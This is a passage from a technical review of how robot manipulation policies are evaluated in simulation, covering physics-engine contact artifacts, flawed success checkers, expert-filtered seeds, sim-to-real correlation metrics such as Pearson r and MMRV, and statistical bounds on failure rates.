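| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

MuJoCo does better by default because its soft contacts take several steps to remove an overlap. More solver iterations usually bring an engine closer to the solution of its equations, but here they nearly doubled the exit speed. They can't help if the equations require removing the whole overlap at once.

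In a separate test that included Bullet, the can started 20 millimeters deep in the basket's floor. With default settings, Bullet pushed it out at 1.02 meters per second, close to MuJoCo's 1.05 and well below PhysX's 4.20. Bullet's error reduction parameter controls how strongly the simulator corrects an overlap in each step. When Zhou and colleagues raised the parameter to 0.8, the speed rose to 10.22 meters per second. A PyBullet user who raises it to stop objects from sinking into each other could cause the same kind of ejection. The test did not measure how often Bullet reports false overlaps, and the audit did not include a PyBullet benchmark.

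On MuJoCo benchmarks, SimuGuard found artifacts in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 episodes of RoboCasa, a collection of kitchen tasks. None of the objects moved faster than 1.6 meters per second. But MuJoCo can produce false contacts. In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo calculated that a mug was 243 millimeters deep inside part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimeters. The mug shot out of the gripper, and the episode failed.

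In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, objects begin up to 38 millimeters inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 meters per second. They come to rest before the policy starts, so the effect on scores is small. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2 percent of the episodes that began this way and 94.8 percent of the others. The effect might be larger if a test shortened the wait before the policy starts.

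Scenes that a program reconstructs from photographs are especially prone to such faults, because a small error in an object's estimated position leaves a gap or an overlap. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 50 scenes in PyBullet with a method designed to keep objects stable. The objects still drifted an average of 45 millimeters in ten simulated seconds, compared with 80 for the best earlier method. If a tester moves a cube by 20 millimeters in such a scene, the measured effect could come mostly from drift.

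A person has to check SimuGuard's flags, because only 26 percent of the episodes it flagged on RoboLab, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contained a real artifact. After this review, the estimated success rate of π0.5 rose only from 28.1 to 28.5 percent. A different rule, which looked for objects that stay attached to an open gripper, flagged 179 of 4,800 RoboLab episodes. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 of these, and in 10 the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it.

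### Checkers that disagree with the instruction

Even when the physics is right, the checker can score the result incorrectly. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of 142 tasks in RoboTwin, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks. In a phantom success, the checker accepts an episode that doesn't satisfy the instruction, and in a silent failure, it rejects one that does.

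Their method uses a language model to look for likely mistakes and the simulator to test them:

1. The model describes what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts.
2. From the differences, it proposes up to four situations that the checker would score incorrectly.
3. It writes a program that creates each situation in the simulator, if possible with ordinary robot motions, and runs the unmodified checker.
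4. A second model, which doesn't see the code, judges from rendered images whether the robot has done what the instruction asks.

The model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the checker gave the predicted verdict. The image review rejected about two thirds of these. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two human annotators agreed that all 61 were defects. The true number may be higher, because the audit could find only defects that appeared in the situations the model proposed.

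| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Change in success rates with repaired checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 20 | 11 | −2.7 to −3.9 points |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | 0 to −3.8 points |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | +0.9 to +9.1 points |

Many of RoboTwin's errors come from checking the command sent to the gripper instead of the fingers. In one case, the robot holds a computer mouse 21 centimeters above its stand and receives the command to open the gripper. The checker reports success on the next physics step, while the fingers are still closed, and the episode ends. Song and colleagues continued ten episodes that had ended with the object still in the gripper, and in all ten the object reached the right place. The success is therefore correct but early for a policy that would go on to release the object, though a policy that would have stopped at that point gets the same credit.

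Other checkers leave out part of the task or add requirements. One RoboTwin checker accepts a bottle that the robot was instructed to shake but only lifted. A RoboCasa365 checker counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo rejects a figure 8 that the robot placed upside down, even though it looks the same either way.

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes again to measure the effect on real policies. The repaired checkers test whether the fingers exert force on the object. They also require the conditions to hold for one second, so a tower of blocks that topples 60 milliseconds after the robot finishes it no longer counts as a success.

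The repairs changed up to 9.1 percent of a policy's verdicts (10 of 110 episodes), but the order of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. For RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the comparison covered only tasks with known defects, so the effect on a full benchmark score would be smaller.

Scores on single tasks changed far more. In a task that requires pressing a bell, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95 to 20 percent and π0.5 lost all of its successes, while LingBot-VA lost none. The original checker had accepted contacts across an air gap of up to 2 centimeters, probably because SAPIEN, which RoboTwin runs on, starts reporting a contact when two surfaces come within that distance.

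Such defects can distort a robustness test more than they distort a ranking. In another RoboTwin task, which requires the robot to put a stapler on a mat, the checker rejected a stapler turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction doesn't mention its angle. If camera noise made a policy place the stapler slightly crooked, measured success would fall sharply even though the robot still completed the task. The bell task could hide a real loss of accuracy, since a policy that missed the bell by a centimeter because of noise would still pass.

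### Seeds chosen by a scripted expert

RoboTwin scores a policy only on seeds where RoboTwin's own scripted controller, the expert, passes the checker. This is meant to exclude unsolvable scenes, but it also excludes scenes that are merely difficult for the expert. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the evaluation of LingBot-VA scored 2,060 episodes and skipped 968 seeds, almost a third of all the seeds tried. For one task, putting an object in a cabinet, it skipped 272 seeds to obtain 40 scored episodes.

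LingBot-VA's overall success rate of 90.8 percent therefore applies only to scenes that the expert could handle. If the policy succeeded on 60 percent of the skipped seeds, its success rate across all seeds would be about 81 percent. The real rate is unknown because the benchmark never runs the policy on the skipped seeds.

Faults in the engine also affect which seeds the filter skips. In the can task, the expert failed on 22 skipped seeds, and 16 of these attempts contained an artifact. With the depenetration limit, 13 of the 16 succeeded. Song and colleagues also point out that a pass by the expert shows only that the checker accepts the expert's way of doing the task.

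In a robustness test, the filter can make a policy look more robust than it is. If the tester moves the objects further each time and reapplies the filter at each distance, more of the difficult scenes drop out as the distance grows, because the expert fails more often. The policy's measured success rate then falls too slowly. It is better to keep the same seeds at every distance and report the expert's success rate next to the policy's.

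### Comparing engines with real motion

The audits can detect impossible motion, but a simulated cube can also move plausibly yet differently from a real one. Measuring that kind of error requires recordings of real objects.

In an influential early comparison, *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) tested Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX for self-consistency, without using real-world measurements. They simulated each system with physics steps of 1/64 of a millisecond, then measured how much the result changed with longer steps. They also tested how long the steps could be before a simulated hand dropped an object.

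MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests, while engines made for games did best on a pile of falling capsules. The three researchers acknowledge that they developed MuJoCo, and all five engines have changed since then. More importantly, the method measures only the error from using long time steps, so an engine with the wrong friction could get a perfect score. In GPUSimBench, Genesis similarly repeated its cube collision exactly but put the cubes in the wrong places.

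Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, recorded 550 real tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each of three engines, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recordings.

| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
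| Drake | 13.5 mm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 mm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 mm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These are good results for a tumbling cube, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that the engines capture most of the motion. But even after tuning, the position errors are about as large as the 15 millimeters of clearance in the earlier gripper example. Drake and Bullet also produced too little bounce. Occasionally, the simulated cube slid when the real one bounced, and the two landed on different faces.

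The friction coefficient measured on the real cube was 0.18, half the value that worked best in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine needs a different value to make up for effects it doesn't model. Entering a measured friction value in PyBullet may therefore produce less accurate motion than fitting the value to recorded motion. The fitted value might not suit a different task, such as holding the cube in a gripper.

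The most relevant PyBullet measurements for robot arms come from Collins, McVicar and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset*. They used 24 motion-capture cameras to record a Kinova arm performing ten tasks. In two tasks, the arm only moved, and in the other eight it pushed or rolled a plastic or wooden object. They repeated each task 20 times, then ran the same commands in PyBullet and in V-REP, a simulator that offers several physics engines.

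Even the arm's own motion differed between the simulators and reality. Across the tasks, its top speed was 0.56 to 1.36 meters per second in reality and 0.32 to 0.69 in the simulators. In the two tasks without an object, its simulated position was off by an average of 13 centimeters in PyBullet and 13 to 21 centimeters in V-REP.

The rolling tasks produced the largest differences. The table gives the average time for which the plastic objects kept moving.

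| Object | Real | PyBullet | V-REP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 68.3 s | 75.8 s | 0 s with every engine, because the arm missed it |
| Cone | 58.1 s | 6.5 s | 68.3 s with ODE, the closest engine |

PyBullet was the closest on the cylinder and the furthest off on the cone. The cylinder result may be a coincidence, because PyBullet's rolling friction was at the default of zero and the cylinder might have kept rolling until the recording ended.

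The error in the objects' final positions shows that a single score can be misleading. Collins and colleagues measured this error in standard deviations of the 20 real repeats. Averaged over the eight tasks, it was 31,467 for PyBullet and 34 to 86 for the V-REP engines. They attribute PyBullet's value to the cylinder. V-REP's arm never touched the cylinder, but this counted as a much smaller error than hitting it and sending it too far.

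Collins and colleagues left most settings at their defaults and say their results are not meant to rank the simulators. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) cites a comparison by Collins and colleagues in which PyBullet did better than V-REP and MuJoCo. That is a reason to try PyBullet, but not evidence about how it will do on a particular task. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018), an earlier paper by Collins, Howard and Leitner, notes that past reviews found no engine that was best at everything. A tester learns more by recording 20 real repeats of the planned task and tuning the engine to match them.

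### Adding noise to a simulator that is wrong

Injected noise makes outcomes vary, but it does not correct errors in the simulator itself. Suppose a policy puts a can in the basket in 98 percent of episodes, but a false contact throws one in ten of those cans back out. The measured success rate is about 88 percent. If camera noise lowers correct placements to 80 percent, the measured rate is 72 percent. Both rates are too low, and running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would make them more precise without correcting them.

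In this example, the error at least affects both conditions equally, but a perturbation can also change how much harm the error does. When Zhou and colleagues raised the mass of RoboTwin's can from 10 to 100 grams, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74 to 96 percent, probably because a false contact throws a heavier can less far. In the test without a robot, the median distance fell from 155 to 73 centimeters. A tester who didn't know about the false contacts might conclude that the policy handles heavy cans better than light ones.

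Varying the physics can help, but only within the limits described earlier. Sampling Bullet's friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4 would include the value that best matched the real cube tosses, but it would not restore the missing bounce. In RoboTwin, adding camera noise, delay or random pushes would not change the threshold that turned a gap into an overlap.

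## The same policies tested in simulation and on real robots

A simulator with the wrong friction or a few false contacts can still be useful if policies that do well in it also do well on a physical robot. The most direct way to check is to run the same policies in both and compare the results. At least six groups published such comparisons in 2026.

### Matching the scenes

A fair comparison needs a simulated scene that resembles the real one. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe building SIMPLER, the scenes in SimplerEnv, to copy two common robot setups. To make the simulated arm respond to commands as the real one does, they replayed commands from recorded demonstrations in the simulator and searched for the motor stiffness and damping that brought the gripper's path closest to the recorded one. They also matched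 the images by putting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and giving the objects textures from photographs.

They did not try to copy every detail of the real setup, because measuring every object's friction and center of mass takes a lot of work. In their view, a simulation only has to be "realistic enough" for its results to correlate well with those from real robots.

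More recent studies also match the position of each object. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view of a real table to show where to put the real objects. This produces paired trials, in which a simulated and a real episode start from matched conditions. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) weighed the objects and adjusted the simulated friction based on how the real objects slid.

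The rules of the test have to match too. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, a trial ends when the program detects success or time runs out, but their real trials have no preset time limit. Hickok used the same time limits in both settings but didn't count the time that a language-model agent spent computing while the arm held still, so the comparison doesn't cover latency. The agent's real episodes lasted a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the fastest policies.

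### Pearson correlation and MMRV

Researchers usually summarize the agreement with two numbers. The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line:

r = sum of [(real − mean real) × (simulated − mean simulated)] / √[sum of (real − mean real)² × sum of (simulated − mean simulated)²]

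Here is an example with three policies.

| Policy | Real rate | Simulated rate | Real − mean | Simulated − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.167 | +0.233 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.033 | −0.167 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.133 | −0.067 |

The products of the last two columns add up to 0.0533, and the squares add up to 0.0467 and 0.0867, so

r = 0.0533 / √(0.0467 × 0.0867) = 0.84

But the simulation puts B and C in the wrong order. Li and colleagues point out that a tester who only wants to pick the better policy needs the order to be right, even if the simulated and real rates don't fall on a straight line. They also note that when all the policies have similar real rates, a little noise can change r drastically. Ordinary rank correlations have a different weakness, since they penalize swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one with a terrible one.

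Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. For pairs in the right order it is zero. Each policy gets its largest violation, and MMRV is the average over all policies. In the example, A's largest violation is 0, while B and C each get 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1:

MMRV = (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.067

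If C's real rate were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same swap would give an MMRV of 0.27. Zero is the best possible value.

### Six comparisons from 2026

Hickok tested four VLAs and a language-model agent on the SO-101, the arm from the latency tests. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on household tasks such as pouring marbles and unscrewing a bottle cap. In *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies, most with touch sensing, on moving three grocery items "firmly" or "gently." In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also counted safety violations, such as knocking over an object. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares one policy's results across eight tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, ran perturbed tasks in three simulators and on a real arm.

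| Study | Design | r calculated across | r for success | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 policies, 45 paired layouts each | Policies | 0.90 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 policies, 3 items, 2 instructions, 50 simulated and 20 real trials each | Policies | 0.998 | 0.010 |
| Peng and colleagues | 3 policies, 4 settings, 30 trials each in simulation and reality | Policy-setting pairs | 0.91 | |
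| X Square Robot | 1 policy, 8 tasks | Tasks | 0.74 | |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 policy, 16 tasks, 3 trials each in simulation and reality | Tasks | 0.91 | |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 5 policies, 9 tasks, 4 kinds of perturbation, 20 simulated and 5 real trials each | Policies, for each perturbation | 0.40 to 0.79, depending on the simulator | 0.030 to 0.128 |

The value for Yu and colleagues is calculated from the success counts they list for each task. *RoboDojo* (2026) has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks on three types of robot, so it could support a similar comparison. However, X Square Robot notes that *RoboDojo* lacks an explicit analysis of how well the simulated results predict the real ones.

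Most of these correlations are high, but they don't all measure the same thing, and a high r doesn't rule out several kinds of error.

### High correlations with the wrong success rates

Pearson's r doesn't change if every simulated rate rises by the same amount, or if all the differences between them shrink by the same factor. Suppose that in some simulator

simulated rate = 0.55 + 0.5 × real rate

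If three policies have success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on real robots and 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 in simulation, the correlation is exactly 1 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0. Yet the third policy fails in half of its real attempts and only a fifth of its simulated ones.

Hickok's results show a similar problem in practice. The agent in the first row is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes code to move the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping.

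| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The five policies rank in the same order in both columns. There are 120 possible orders, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. But the last three policies succeeded in only 11, 8 and 7 of their 45 real episodes, so their order could easily change with another 45 layouts.

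The ranking of the policies carries over to the real arm better than the size of the gaps between them. π0.5 beats MolmoAct2 by 24 points in simulation but only 2 on the real arm. Galaxea 0.5 beats GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the real arm. A developer who improves a policy by 10 points in this simulator can reasonably hope for some improvement on the real arm, but can't say how much.

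Because the trials are paired, Hickok could also count how often the two outcomes disagreed. In 57 of the 225 pairs, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the real arm, while the reverse happened in only 10. Chance alone would split the disagreements roughly evenly.

Some causes of the gap are easy to identify. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also 10 to 30 percent smaller in simulation than in reality. Correcting the bin's mass and the objects' sizes might remove much of the gap.

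Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. The averages for these five policies fit that, but it is not a general rule. In X Square Robot's tests, a policy trained only on real data did worse in simulation, with an 80 percent success rate at putting a spoon in a bowl, compared with 100 percent in reality.

### How the choice of policies and tasks affects the correlation

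A high r is easier to get when success rates vary widely. Two of Wu and colleagues' eight policies never succeeded in either setting, and almost any simulator would get such policies right. Leaving them out lowers r from 0.998 to 0.961, even though the simulator is the same. Of the remaining six policies, one has a real success rate of 67.5 percent, and the others are between 82.5 and 98.3 percent. Leaving out the policy at 67.5 percent as well lowers r to 0.89.

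Adding hopeless policies also lowers (improves) MMRV, because they add nothing to the sum but increase the number of policies in the average. In Wu and colleagues' data, it falls from about 0.014 with six policies to about 0.010 with all eight. Someone choosing between good policies should therefore look only at the agreement among those policies.

Calculating r across tasks can be even more misleading. Imagine two policies and two tasks, with these success rates:

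| Policy | Easy task, real | Easy task, simulated | Hard task, real | Hard task, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Across the four policy-task pairs, r is 0.95, even though on both tasks the policy that does better in simulation does worse on the real robot. It is high only because the easy task is easy in both settings. Pumacay and colleagues' comparison with a real arm has the same problem. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) calculate r across 16 such pairs in *H2RBench*, but they also report MMRV for each task, which would reveal this error.

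Another of Hickok's experiments shows how strong this effect can be. One version of GR00T learned from simulated demonstrations and ran in simulation, and another learned from real demonstrations and ran on the real arm. They were different policies, with overall success rates of 45 and 61 percent, yet their success rates across 15 combinations of task and object type had a correlation of r = 0.86. Their outcomes agreed in 66 percent of the 906 matched episodes, compared with the 49 percent expected from their overall success rates if outcomes were unrelated.

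The GPT-6 Astra comparison has a similar limitation. Astra succeeded in 20 of 48 simulated trials and 22 of 48 real ones. Yu and colleagues emphasize that 10 of the 16 tasks had identical success counts and the other six differed by only one success. But on those 10 tasks, Astra succeeded either in every trial or in none, in both settings, so the counts differed on every task of intermediate difficulty.

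With three trials per task, a difference of one success is 33 percentage points. If Astra's true success rate on a task were 50 percent in both simulation and the real world, the two success counts would match only 31 percent of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that the simulation separates very easy tasks from very hard ones. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks in between, where a perturbation would have the most visible effect.

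### How uncertain is a correlation from five policies?

Hickok gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.97 for r, computed by repeatedly resampling each policy's episodes. The interval accounts for chance variation in the episodes of these five policies, but not for the possibility that five other policies would have given a lower r.

A standard formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher treats the policies themselves as a random sample. It converts r into

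z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For r = 0.90 and five policies, the 95 percent interval for r runs from 0.09 to 0.99. With 20 policies it would be 0.76 to 0.96. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, so it is only a guide for success rates, but it shows how little five policies can establish about the next one.

MMRV is uncertain too. Hickok's value is 0.000, but the interval extends to 0.169. The same caution applies to the repaired version of RoboTwin, because its match with a real robot's ranking also came from five models.

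Wang, Xu and colleagues' results show how unstable such numbers can be. They compared the rankings of the same five policies in simulation and on real robots using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the simulated benchmark VLA-Arena, the correlation was 1.0 with reworded instructions and 0.0 with changed images. Some of this difference may be genuine, since a simulator can handle language well and lighting badly. But each success rate on real robots came from only 45 episodes, so a few different outcomes could have reordered policies with similar rates.

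### When the agreement does not carry over

SIMPLER is the clearest example of a simulator whose good results weren't repeated in a later comparison. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real success over about 1,500 episodes. Two years later, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested SIMPLER and found an average correlation (r) of 0.40, compared with 0.73 for VLA-Arena, which runs on MuJoCo, and 0.79 for REALM, which runs on Isaac Sim.

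This experiment used newer policies than the original, and its real robot was of a different type from the two that SIMPLER was designed to copy. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that the original result was wrong. It suggests that a simulator's agreement with reality depends on the robot, tasks and policies, and that testers shouldn't assume agreement found for one combination will hold for others.

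Zhou, Atreya and colleagues found that the policy alone can affect how well simulated results match real ones. *AutoEval* (2025) describes their system for running and scoring tests on real robots automatically, which reduces the evaluator's time by more than 99 percent. They also compared real results with those from the SIMPLER simulator. The two sometimes matched well, for example for opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink, while its success rate on the real robot was high.

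### Precise tasks, safety violations and grip force

X Square Robot copied eight real scenes and tuned the simulated arms until their paths matched the real ones to within millimeters. On five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by color, the correlation between simulated and real results (r) was 0.96. Three precise tasks were much harder in simulation than on the real robots: putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, sliding a ring onto a rod, and stacking three cups. Including them lowered r to 0.74. The correlation of 0.84 in the report's summary is for a progress score, which includes partial credit.

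The glasses task had a success rate of 70 percent on the real robot and 0 percent in simulation. If the simulated arm fails to place the glasses properly, their legs may fold, which the policy can't handle. A miss does less harm in the spoon task. The real arm picked up the spoon on the first try, whereas the simulated arm needed ten attempts in one example, and X Square Robot reports that nearly every simulated episode involved retries.

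Simulated and real results on the general tasks therefore agree partly because the policy has time to try again. With a shorter time limit, success with the spoon would probably fall sharply in simulation but hardly change on the real arm.

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, simulated and real results agreed far less on safety violations than on task success. The two types of task were taking an object out of a cluttered group and opening a drawer without knocking anything over. Across 12 combinations of policy and setting, the correlation (r) between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for success without a violation, and 0.09 for the violation rate alone. The simulation put two policies in a definite order by violation rate in six cases, and the real order matched in only two of them.

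They conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. Simulation does predict which policy succeeds more often without a violation, probably because that measure largely follows task success, but it doesn't predict which policy has more violations.

The correlation of 0.09 should be read with caution. For 12 combinations, Fisher's formula gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.6, which rules out a strong correlation but not a moderate one. Also, a program detected the violations in simulation while an operator judged the real ones, and the scenes matched only approximately. Still, a tester shouldn't rely on a correlation for task success to predict how often a robot will knock things over.

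Grip force can also differ between simulation and the real robot when success rates are similar. Wu and colleagues measured the grip force of their four best policies as the sum of the forces at the two fingertips. When told to hold an object firmly, these policies gripped with an average of 19 to 20 newtons in simulation and 9 to 16 on the robot. The largest difference was for the cookies, which one policy gripped with 24.5 newtons in simulation and 6.9 on the robot, although its success rates were 100 percent in simulation and 90 percent on the robot.

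With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the simulated grip could resist a push of about 12 newtons and the real one about 3.4. The real force readings contain sensor errors, which may account for part of the difference. But if the readings are even roughly right, a simulated push test would make this grip look far more secure than it is, even though the success rates in simulation and on the real robot were nearly identical.

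### Whether the effect of a perturbation carries over

A claim about robustness is a claim about a change, for example that camera noise lowers a policy's success rate by 20 points. Checking it takes four success rates for the same policy, with and without the perturbation in both settings:

error in the drop = (simulated clean − simulated perturbed) − (real clean − real perturbed)

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't guarantee that this error is small. In the earlier example with a perfect correlation, a perturbation that lowers real success from 0.80 to 0.50 lowers simulated success only from 0.95 to 0.80, which is half the real drop.

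Few studies measure whether a policy's success rate drops by the same amount in simulation and on a real robot when noise, latency or disturbances are added. Pumacay and colleagues correlated the success rates themselves, not the drops. The latency tests on a real arm confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

Peng and colleagues come closer, because they ran the same policies with and without a change in the target's color or the objects' positions. The success rate moved in the same direction in simulation and on the real robot in every case but one, where the real success rate was already about as low as it could go. Each success rate comes from 30 episodes, so the standard error of a single drop can be as high as 13 percentage points. With that many episodes, the tests can detect a very large drop but can't distinguish a drop of 10 points from one of 25.

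Wang, Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They perturbed the images, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects themselves, which they replaced with unfamiliar ones. For each policy, they calculated

sensitivity = (highest success − success with this perturbation) / (highest success − lowest success)

The highest and lowest values are those across the kinds of perturbation, so the mildest perturbation scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table shows the averages over the five policies.

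| Setting | Images | Layout | Instruction | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

REALM matches the pattern seen on the real robot fairly well. A developer using VLA-Arena would conclude that new layouts are the main weakness and might collect training data for the wrong problem. In SIMPLER, image changes look like a serious problem, although they were the mildest perturbation on the real robot.

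However, this formula removes the size of the drops. Suppose a policy's real success rates under four perturbations are 80, 75, 60 and 40 percent, and its simulated rates are 90, 89, 86 and 82 percent. The sensitivities are 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1 in both settings, but the difference in success rate between the mildest and worst perturbations is 40 points in reality and 8 in simulation. The formula also doesn't use the unperturbed success rate. The results are good evidence that REALM can show which kind of perturbation a policy handles worst, but not that it can show how much the policy's success rate will fall.

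Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that briefly training the policies on data from REALM improved the agreement. The average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041, and MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. They warn that too much of this training can fit a policy to fixed movements and hide how well it generalizes. If the robot keeps its original policy, the policy tested in simulation is also different from the one that will control the robot.

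### Exact copies or many varied scenes

Researchers who build simulated tests have to decide whether to copy a few real scenes as exactly as possible or to generate many different ones.

The main argument for exact copies is that they expose errors in the simulator. When a paired trial succeeds in simulation but fails on the robot, someone can look for the reason, which is how the light bin in SO-101 Bench was noticed. Careful copies may also predict success better. Hickok cites an experiment with ten comparisons in which carefully made objects and scenes gave an r of 0.90, while a default reconstruction gave 0.51.

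Simulated objects may not need to match the real ones exactly. When Wang, Xu and colleagues replaced a banana in REALM with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog, the policies' success rates changed but their ranking did not. They conclude that the realism of the simulator matters more than matching the object exactly. The experiment covered one task and supports that conclusion for rankings, but not for success rates.

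Varied scenes better expose policies that have memorized their surroundings. X Square Robot argues that developers can tune a policy to a small, fixed set of scenes, even unintentionally. Its benchmark has 44 tasks and varies the objects, lighting, instructions and table height, depending on the task. The strongest policy succeeded in 53.9 percent of episodes in scenes like those in its training data and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. Tests in a handful of exactly copied scenes could easily have missed this drop. Varied scenes are also closer to how people use robots, since developers can't copy every kitchen in advance.

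But X Square Robot validated its simulator on copies of eight real scenes, not on the varied ones, so the drop of almost 20 points has not been checked on real robots. The copied scenes show that the simulator can be badly wrong about precise tasks, and nobody has measured whether it is more or less accurate in the varied scenes.

The two approaches work well together. A tester could generate 500 varied scenes in simulation from objects that the laboratory owns, choose 40 of them at random and build those on a real table, half with the perturbation and half without. The 500 scenes would test the policy, while comparing real and simulated results on the 40 would test the simulator. Choosing the 40 at random matters because people tend to pick scenes that are easy to build, and the simulator may be more accurate for those than for the rest.

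## Estimating the failure rate of a deployed robot from simulated trials

A company that wants to deploy a robot arm usually needs to know how often it will fail, for example how many cubes out of 10,000 it will drop. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of episodes, but these give a precise failure rate only for the simulated robot. Estimating the physical robot's failure rate also requires real trials, and a great many of them if failures are rare.

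### A thousand episodes without a failure

Suppose a policy puts the cube in the tray in all 1,000 simulated episodes. Its failure rate p in the simulator may still be above zero, because a policy that rarely fails can get through 1,000 episodes by luck. For n independent episodes, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

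(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. A single failure among them would raise it to about 0.47 percent. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 episodes without a failure, which would take a real arm 500 hours at one minute per attempt.

Small tests give very weak bounds on a robot's failure rate. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reports an interval of 0 to 20 percent for the success rate of policies that never succeeded in 15 real trials. By the same calculation, 15 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 20 percent.

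The bound assumes that the episodes are independent, so repeated runs of one seed don't count as separate episodes. It also requires new seeds after a developer retrains the policy to fix failures. If a developer finds three failures among 1,000 seeds and retrains the policy until they disappear, the bound doesn't apply to 1,000 episodes without a failure on the same seeds, because the developer selected the policy for succeeding on them.

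Even with new seeds, the bound applies only to the simulator's physics and to the perturbations the program draws. If the simulated cube has twice the friction of the real one, a policy with the 1.5-newton grip from the earlier example could pass a million simulated episodes and drop every real cube.

### Adding the difference between paired trials

If each outcome counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, then by definition

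real success rate = simulated success rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome)

This is useful because the tester can estimate the two terms from different data. Thousands of simulated episodes give the simulated rate, and a smaller number of paired trials gives the average difference. With N simulated episodes and n separate pairs,

standard error = √(variance of simulated outcomes / N + variance of the difference / n)

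Running more simulations increases only N, so it shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

For example, take 50 pairs and a policy that succeeds in 60 percent of real attempts. Suppose that only the simulated attempt succeeds in 9 percent of pairs, and only the real one in 1 percent. The simulated success rate is then 68 percent and the average difference is −8 points. The variance of the difference is

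0.09 + 0.01 − 0.08² = 0.0936

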